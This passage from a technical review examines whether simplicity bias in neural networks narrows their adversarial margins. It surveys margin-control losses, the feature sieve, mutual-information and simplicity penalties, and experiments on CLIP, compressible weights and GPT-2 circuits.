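They call y·f(x) the margin, but it is an output margin, not a distance in the input. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger output margin. Puli and colleagues propose losses that stop rewarding it beyond some point, which they call margin control. With m = y·f(x) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the four losses are:

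| Loss | Change to log(1 + e^(−m)) |
| --- | --- |
| σ-damp | Replaces m with m·(1 − σ(m/T)) |
| σ-stitch | Replaces m with 2u − m once m exceeds u |
| Marg-log | Adds λ·log(1 + m²) |
| Spectral decoupling | Adds λ·m² |

The settings T, u and λ determine where the loss is lowest. This minimum is at m = u for σ-stitch and at m ≈ 1.28T for σ-damp. The paper gives 0.278T for σ-damp, but that is the damped output at the minimum, not m.

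Puli and colleagues tested these losses on three datasets with known shortcuts. The shortcut is the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA (where the task is to recognize blond hair), and the mention of certain demographic groups in CivilComments (where the task is to detect toxic comments). The table gives accuracy on the worst-affected combination of label and shortcut, averaged over two runs, when no shortcut labels were available for training or tuning.

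| Loss | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| σ-damp | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 76.7% | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| Marg-log | 74.2% | 77.9% | 66.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

All four losses improved on cross-entropy on every dataset, and training took no longer. Ordinary tuning can also provide part of the gain. On CelebA, varying the learning rate and weight decay changed the worst-group accuracy of cross-entropy by more than 20 percentage points, and the best setting kept the outputs from growing.

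These results do not show that input margins widened. In the linear example, margin control reduces the input margin on the training set. Cross-entropy tends towards a model that also uses the shortcut and the noise, which gives it a wider margin but makes it fail when the shortcut fails. A model that uses only the stable coordinate has an ℓ2 margin of 1 and keeps working in that case.

### Reconstructing features from the logits

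Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute the bias partly to repetition of features in the hidden layers. They trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits and examined the 32 units that feed its last layer. Although colour was a less reliable clue than shape, 26 units closely tracked colour and only four tracked shape.

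Repeating a feature in the hidden layer can reduce a classifier's input margin, even when the last layer maximizes the margin in the hidden layer. Suppose two input coordinates, x₁ and x₂, are each at least 0.5 for one class and at most −0.5 for the other, and the hidden layer contains five copies of x₁ and one of x₂. The maximum-margin classifier on the hidden layer gives all six units equal weight, so it computes 5x₁ + x₂. Its ℓ2 input margin is 3/√26 ≈ 0.59, while x₁ + x₂ would have a margin of 0.71.

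The remedy is to require that the hidden features h(x) can be reconstructed from the logits. The added penalty is

‖h(x) − T(Wᵀh(x))‖,

where W holds the last layer's weights and T is a second, learned mapping. Logits that carried information only about colour could not be used to reconstruct the units that track shape. In the two-coordinate example, Addepalli and colleagues proved that minimizing this penalty, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, gives the five copies together the same weight as the single unit. That restores the margin of 0.71.

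The experimenter first trains the network in the ordinary way, then retrains only the last layer with the penalty, and finally freezes that layer and retrains the rest. Without the freeze, the network could satisfy the penalty by discarding its complex features, which would leave less to reconstruct.

Addepalli and colleagues tested the method on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, using a separate ResNet-18 for each half of the image. They replaced the digit's hidden features with their average over all digits to measure how well the network could classify from the photograph alone.

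| Training | Accuracy from the photograph alone |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 51.9% |
| Last layer retrained with the penalty | 59.1% |
| All three stages | 68.1% |
| Ordinary, with digits randomized in training | 88.5% |

Accuracy from the digits alone also rose, from 97.4% to 99.5%, so the method did not improve the use of one feature at the expense of the other. The test is easier than redrawing the digits, because an average digit does not suggest a wrong class. The ordinary network already did much better than the 10% expected from guessing, so this version does not reproduce extreme simplicity bias. The main experiments measured accuracy, not resistance to attack. Across five standard datasets with unfamiliar visual styles or settings, average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.8%.

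### Erasing simple features from early layers

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, assume that simple features are available in a network's early layers. They attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternate between two steps:

1. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from that layer, without changing the main network.
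2. The layers below it change so that the auxiliary network gives every class the same probability.

The second step erases the features the auxiliary network was using, while the main network continues to train on the label. The depth and position of the auxiliary network control how complex the erased features can be.

On MNIST-CIFAR, they tuned these settings on validation images with randomized digits. Accuracy with randomized digits was then 62.4% (±4.6), compared with 58.1% (±1.6) for ordinary training. Accuracy with randomized photographs was 48.9%, compared with 100% for ordinary training. The network had stopped using the digits but had learned to use the photographs only slightly. The digit is probably the more robust feature, so this shift away from it could easily narrow the input margin.

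Results on natural photographs were much better. On a dataset of human activities with unfamiliar backgrounds, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 65.8% without any validation images from the shifted distribution. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers misclassified, it rose from 24.9% to 40.0%. Such photographs are sometimes called natural adversarial examples, but accuracy on them does not measure the size of the perturbation needed to change a prediction.

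### Penalizing dependence on a simpler model

Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, first train a model that is too simple to learn the complex features, such as a linear classifier or a shallow convolutional network. They then train the full network with the loss

classification loss + λ·I(M; Mₛ | Y),

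where M and Mₛ are the predictions of the full and simple models and Y is the label. The second term is conditional mutual information, which measures how much one model's predictions reveal about the other's once the label is known. Without conditioning on the label, the penalty would discourage both models from being right.

If the simple model is always right, its predicted class gives no information beyond the label, so the conditional mutual information is zero. The method can still work because it estimates this quantity from predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes. It can therefore penalize the full network for being more confident on the examples where the simple model is also more confident.

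Vasudeva and colleagues tested the penalty on data with one linear coordinate and one 3-slab or 5-slab coordinate. Ordinary training gave a nearly straight boundary, while training with the penalty gave one that followed both coordinates and had a visibly larger margin. This is direct evidence that a single network can recover some of the lost margin, but the larger margin was seen in a plot of the boundary, not measured.

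On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 84.3% when shortcut labels were available for tuning. A shallow convolutional network worked best as the simple model there, because a linear network could not recognize backgrounds and a deep network also learned the birds. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose from 32.6% (±0.6) to 35.5% (±2.6).

### Training for more simplicity

Zhang and colleagues instead penalized complexity by adding the network's effective degree to the loss. They usually sampled four points on each line between two inputs and fit a cubic. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

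| Network and test | Ordinary training | With the simplicity penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Larger vision transformer, ImageNet | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| The same, with a stronger training recipe | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, average of five shifted test sets | 44.0% | 45.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, average of five shifted test sets | 53.7% | 55.3% |

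The team took CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and trained it further on ImageNet. The penalty also improved performance on unseen levels of four video games and slightly improved a language model's results on three text-classification tasks.

The penalty did not reduce reliance on digits in MNIST-CIFAR. A classifier that uses only the digit can change smoothly from one class to the other as one stacked image blends into another, so the penalty does not push training toward using the photograph.

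On ImageNet-A, one of the five shifted test sets, the larger CLIP model's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 39.8%. The feature sieve and the mutual-information penalty, which are meant to reduce simplicity bias, also improved accuracy on ImageNet-A. Better accuracy under distribution shift is therefore weak evidence that a method has reduced simplicity bias, and even weaker evidence about the input margin.

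| Method | Knowledge required beyond class labels | Main benchmarks | Adversarial margin measured in the main experiments? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral decoupling | Attacked or shifted data for tuning | Crescents, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Coloured MNIST | Yes, with PGD |
| Other margin-control losses | None, though shortcut labels help tuning | CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments | No |
| Feature reconstruction | None | Ten-class MNIST-CIFAR, unfamiliar visual styles | No |
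| Feature sieve | On MNIST-CIFAR, which feature to randomize for tuning | MNIST-CIFAR, activities, ImageNet-A | No |
| Mutual-information penalty | A suitable simple model, and shortcut labels for some tuning | Slabs, Waterbirds, ImageNet-A | No, only a plotted boundary on slabs |
| Simplicity penalty | None | CIFAR-10, ImageNet, shifted ImageNet sets, MNIST-CIFAR | No |

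## Testing the explanation on natural images and larger models

The experiments on constructed data show that simplicity bias can narrow a network's margin, but not whether it does so in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Shah and colleagues raised this point in 2020.

### The reviewers' objection

One reviewer argued that anyone can construct a dataset on which a learner that favours simple solutions will fail, so the authors needed to show that their datasets resemble real ones. The reviewer accepted simplicity bias as one possible reason for fragility, but called it "a large leap of faith" to name it as the cause elsewhere. The paper also offered no way to count linear pieces outside its own datasets. Another reviewer objected that the draft overused the word "explains".

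In their reply, the authors argued that their datasets were realistic and agreed to acknowledge that the results apply to specific, constructed data. The first reviewer raised their score by a point but did not find the argument decisive. The second lowered theirs by a point because the paper still overclaimed.

In the published version, Shah and colleagues italicize "could" and give two reasons for conjecturing that the problem extends to other datasets. First, their data, like photographs, combine features that differ in simplicity and predictive power. Second, networks trained on their data fail in several of the ways that ordinary networks do. The second reason is weak because other causes can produce the same failures. The paper also keeps some of the stronger wording, such as the claim that extreme simplicity bias "explains" why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

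A convincing test on photographs would need a measure of simplicity chosen before robustness is measured. The experimenter would then strengthen or weaken the bias while keeping the training data and ordinary accuracy the same, and measure the margin with several strong attacks. Experiments with spectral decoupling on CIFAR-10 varied the bias under these controls but tested robustness only with PGD.

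### Changing the bias of CLIP models

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) come closest to testing the explanation on natural images and larger models, in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They fine-tuned the image encoders of three CLIP models (two ResNets and a vision transformer) on CIFAR-10.

They measure simplicity by the level of detail a network responds to. They split two photographs from different classes into coarse, medium and fine detail (low, middle and high spatial frequencies), then gradually replace one frequency band of the first photograph with the same band of the second. The network's sensitivity to that band is the total change in its output during the replacement, divided by the distance between the two photographs in that band. They treat a high ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity as a strong simplicity bias.

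To change the bias of the ResNets, they replaced each ReLU with the average of two smooth approximations to it:

½·x·σ(βx/(1 − β)) + ½·(1 − β)·log(1 + e^(x/(1 − β))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Lower values of β give a smoother function and a higher ratio. As β approaches 1, both halves become the ordinary ReLU, which is the sharpest function in the family. The method could therefore strengthen the bias of the ResNets but not weaken it. In the transformer, the team multiplied the weights of every normalization layer by a factor γ, which can move the bias in either direction.

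The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. The last column below gives results for an attack that adds momentum to its gradient steps.

| Network | Setting | Coarse-to-fine ratio | Accuracy, unattacked | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, momentum attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | β = 1.0 | 1.59 | 96.0% | 41.2% | 27.5% |
| ResNet-50 | β = 0.9 | 2.01 | 96.2% | 40.7% | 23.2% |
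| ResNet-50 | β = 0.8 | 2.24 | 96.4% | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-50 | β = 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7% | 26.6% | 17.7% |
| ResNet-101 | β = 1.0 | 0.57 | 96.9% | 33.9% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-101 | β = 0.9 | 0.64 | 97.2% | 35.5% | 30.1% |
| ResNet-101 | β = 0.8 | 0.58 | 97.4% | 22.4% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-101 | β = 0.7 | 0.85 | 97.0% | 22.7% | 18.0% |
| Transformer | γ = 1.5 | 2.64 | 97.7% | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Transformer | γ = 1.2 | 2.77 | 97.9% | 22.6% | 15.3% |
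| Transformer | γ = 1.0 | 3.18 | 98.1% | 21.7% | 16.7% |
| Transformer | γ = 0.9 | 3.31 | 98.0% | 17.3% | 13.5% |

Within each network, a stronger simplicity bias generally went with lower accuracy under attack, as the simplicity-bias explanation predicts, while ordinary accuracy barely changed. A stronger bias also improved the ResNets' accuracy on newly collected CIFAR-style photographs, so strengthening it did not simply make the networks worse.

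There are exceptions. ResNet-101 was slightly more robust at β = 0.9 than at 1.0. Under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, the transformer's accuracy went up and down as γ changed. Under Pixle, which rearranges pixels and needs no gradients, the transformer did best with its original weights, and the ResNets showed a clear drop in accuracy only at β = 0.7.

ResNet-101's accuracy under PGD fell by 13 percentage points between β = 0.9 and 0.8, even though its measured simplicity bias went down slightly. Chang and colleagues suggest that numerical instability affected the bias measurement. If the measurement is right, something about smoothing other than simplicity bias made the network easier to attack.

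The attacks look unreliable. BIM repeats the FGSM step several times, so with the same budget it should normally lower accuracy at least as much. Yet ResNet-50 kept 88.3% accuracy under BIM and 53.9% under FGSM. Its 41.2% accuracy under PGD is also surprisingly high at this budget for a network with no adversarial training.

Smoothing could bias the comparison too. A smoother network has smoother gradients, which are easier for an attacker to follow, so accuracy under attack could fall even if the decision boundary stayed where it was. Perturbations made on the smoothest ResNet-50 were slightly better at fooling an unmodified ResNet-101, lowering its accuracy to 53.5% instead of 55.3%. The team attributes this to simplicity, but better gradients would have the same effect. Strong gradient-free attacks with a fixed budget would help separate these two explanations.

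The measure of simplicity has a similar weakness. Chang and colleagues introduced it in the same paper and supported it by showing that it changed with settings they already expected to affect the bias. An older measure, the total change in output along a straight line between two photographs, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 for ResNet-50 at every value of β.

Earlier results suggested that the same kind of smoothing can make networks more robust. *Curvature Tuning* (Hu and Balestriero, 2025) smoothed the activations of trained networks without retraining them. With one type of smoothing, accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack rose from 11.2% to 14.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 6.6% on ImageNet. These gains came at β = 0.99 and 0.94, much milder smoothing than the β = 0.8 at which the ResNets became clearly more fragile. The figures also seem to be for the best β in each test. Since β = 1 gives back the original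 network, choosing the best β can never show a loss.

Even a sound version of this result could have another explanation. A robust classifier may need to be more complex than a non-robust one, as in Nakkiran's constructed tasks, regardless of whether training favors simple ones.

### Dependence on a few directions

Because their definition of simplicity bias refers to input directions, Morwani and colleagues could test for it in natural images without listing the features.

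As in their ensemble experiments, they trained only a small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, on the output features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. They took the strongest directions in the small network's first-layer weights, then combined one photograph's values along those directions with another photograph's values along the remaining directions.

| Dataset | Strong directions | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy, other directions replaced | Accuracy, strong directions replaced | Accuracy of a second network trained without the strong directions |
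| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |

A few strong directions almost completely determined the predicted class, although the others held nearly as much information about the class. The dependence was less extreme than on the slab data. Replacing the other directions changed the network's outputs by 25% to 34% of their size, whereas the slab networks' outputs hardly changed. Accuracy on Waterbirds stays above 50% when the strong directions are replaced because the classes are unequal in size.

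This is good evidence that low-dimensional dependence occurs with natural images, but only in a small network that takes pretrained features as input. ImageNet training had already shaped those features to separate classes, including all ten in Imagenette, so the experiment can't show what a deep network does when it learns from pixels.

A classifier can depend on only one direction without losing any margin. Suppose most positive examples are at (1, 5) and a few at (1, 0), with negative examples at (−1, −5) and (−1, 0). A classifier that uses only x₁ ignores x₂, which alone would classify most examples correctly, yet it has an ℓ2 margin of 1, the largest possible on this data. Morwani and colleagues tested robustness only with random noise, so the link to adversarial margins on these datasets is untested.

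The idea that low-dimensional dependence causes fragility is not new; *Trust but Verify* (2019) calls it feature compression. If a classifier reduces a high-dimensional input to a low-dimensional summary, an attacker can concentrate a small perturbation on whatever affects the summary.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They made networks more compressible, meaning that a few neurons or directions dominate each layer's weights, and then attacked the networks.

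The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches inputs along different directions. Suppose a layer has 400 singular values whose squares sum to 1. If they are all equal, each is 1/20, but if one dominates, it is close to 1 and stretches a perturbation along its direction about 20 times as much. This narrows the input margin only if the layer stretches the perturbation by a larger factor than the separation between the classes, which has to be checked by experiment.

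In the first experiments, the team increased compressibility while holding the overall size of the weights fixed, so larger weights could not account for the result. Accuracy under attack fell for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and for a CLIP model tested on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it also fell as a share of ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall, but the more compressible ones remained less robust than the others.

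Increasing the size of the weights made a fully connected network easier to attack one image at a time, while increasing compressibility also made it vulnerable to universal perturbations. Shah and colleagues had linked these perturbations to reliance on one simple feature, and a few dominant directions have a similar effect.

Barsbey and colleagues mainly used the AutoPGD attack (also called APGD), and they report similar results with other attacks and budgets. They ran the ART library's version, whose ℓ1 attack performed poorly in the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, although Barsbey's tests used ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Their evidence is stronger than that of the CLIP smoothing study, but it concerns a different cause. They forced the weights to be compressible, and did not show that ordinary training makes them so or that the dominant directions correspond to simple features.

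### Simpler tasks and simpler representations

In other experiments, simpler classifiers were more robust. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, call a classifier simpler if it has fewer output classes. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with from two labels, such as "dog" and "other", to all ten. They then gave every network the same task of separating the first class from the rest. Because a network with more classes has more boundaries to cross, they counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image across the boundary between the first class and the rest.

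Networks with fewer labels were more robust on average across 20 random orderings of the classes. Going from ten classes to six made little difference, but going to four or two helped substantially. By contrast, extra labels slightly improved the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on unattacked images.

The team then built a ten-class classifier from ten adversarially trained networks, each of which recognizes one class. Under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 61.5% for a single ResNet-18. The gain was larger with a smaller convolutional architecture, where accuracy rose from 47.4% to 55.4%. The ten networks' input gradients were nearly perpendicular, so a perturbation that fooled one had little effect on the others.

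This does not contradict the simplicity-bias explanation, because Qian and colleagues simplified the task and did not examine which features the networks used. A two-class network might rely on more features than a ten-class one, or on features with wider gaps. Its robustness may also come from using all its capacity on the one boundary the test measures.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) connects robustness with simpler internal representations in a language model. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, with and without adversarial perturbations. The perturbations changed the vectors that represent words, not the words themselves. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current language models.

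Adversarial training reduced the increase in loss under attack from 1.64 to 0.36. Both the standard and the adversarially trained model still almost always chose the right name to complete a sentence, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Elimadi used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. At the relevant words, 1,612 features were active in the standard model and 1,196, or 26% fewer, in the adversarially trained one.

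Elimadi also looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connections between the model's components, that reproduces the behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's task score that remains when every connection outside the circuit carries values from a prompt with the names swapped.

| Faithfulness required | Connections, standard model | Connections, robust model |
| --- | --- | --- |
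| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The advantage at 90% and 95% held for all four robust models that passed the study's checks, and for a pair trained on different text. But a model with fewer active features did not need a smaller circuit at every level of faithfulness.

Because adversarial training changed both robustness and representations, the study does not show that simpler representations made the model robust. Learning to resist attacks may instead have simplified the representations. Elimadi cites earlier work in which robust models represented fewer features because they had mostly dropped non-robust ones. Dropping features with narrow gaps could widen a margin, just as adding features with wide gaps does on the slab data.

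### Features, functions and circuits

The reviewer who questioned whether the slab results generalize also asked Shah and colleagues to distinguish simple features from simple functions. The later studies make this distinction more important because each measures something different.

| Study | What counts as simpler | Robustness when simpler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues | Relying on a feature that needs fewer thresholds | Lower |
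| Chang and colleagues | Responding less to fine detail than to coarse | Usually lower |
| Morwani and colleagues | Depending on fewer input directions | Not attacked |
| Barsbey and colleagues | Weights dominated by fewer neurons or directions | Lower |
| Qian and colleagues | Fewer output classes | Higher |
| Elimadi | Fewer active features, and smaller circuits at high faithfulness | Higher, after adversarial training |

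These kinds of simplicity can vary independently. On LMS-5, x₁ has the same margin as the steep, clipped version of it that minimizes the spectral-decoupling loss, but the clipped version would be more complex by many measures. A classifier that uses a single 7-slab coordinate depends on only one direction, but that feature is complex.

Two networks can compute the same function with circuits of different sizes. If one network computes x₁ in a single unit and an equivalent network spreads the calculation over ten, the second has a larger circuit but the same margin. A finding that "simple" networks are more or less robust is therefore relevant to simplicity bias only if it also shows which predictive features the networks use and how widely those features separate the classes.

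### Rival causes of small margins

Shah and colleagues list several other proposed causes of adversarial examples. An experiment could distinguish three of them from simplicity bias.

Another explanation for small margins is that natural data contain features that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse, and networks learn them because they are useful. This explanation overlaps with simplicity bias when the fragile feature is also simple. To separate the two, an experimenter could add faint patterns to photographs of two classes, as Tao and colleagues did, in two versions. In the first, each class has its own pattern. In the second, every image has two patterns, each either normal or inverted, and the class depends on whether they match, so no linear classifier can determine the class from the patterns. If networks neglect the photograph only in the first version,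 where the pattern is simple, then simplicity matters. If they neglect it in both, predictive power alone may be enough to make them rely on the patterns.

Another proposed cause of small margins is too little training data, since learning a robust classifier can take more data than learning an accurate one. Qian and colleagues support this account by noting that adversarially trained networks can fit their training set almost perfectly and still generalize poorly under attack. If lack of data is the main cause, margins should widen steadily as the training set grows, whereas under simplicity bias they should change little as long as the simple feature remains as accurate as the complex ones.

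High dimension might also make small margins unavoidable for any accurate classifier. A classifier with similar accuracy and a much wider margin on the same data would be evidence against this. The best defended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison provides some evidence of this kind, since it is accurate and fairly robust.

Elimadi reviews a more recent proposal that small margins result from superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. If so, widening the hidden layers should reduce the interference and increase the margin. Under simplicity bias, the margin should not increase if the wider network still relies on the same feature, as a network with 2,000 hidden units did on slab data.
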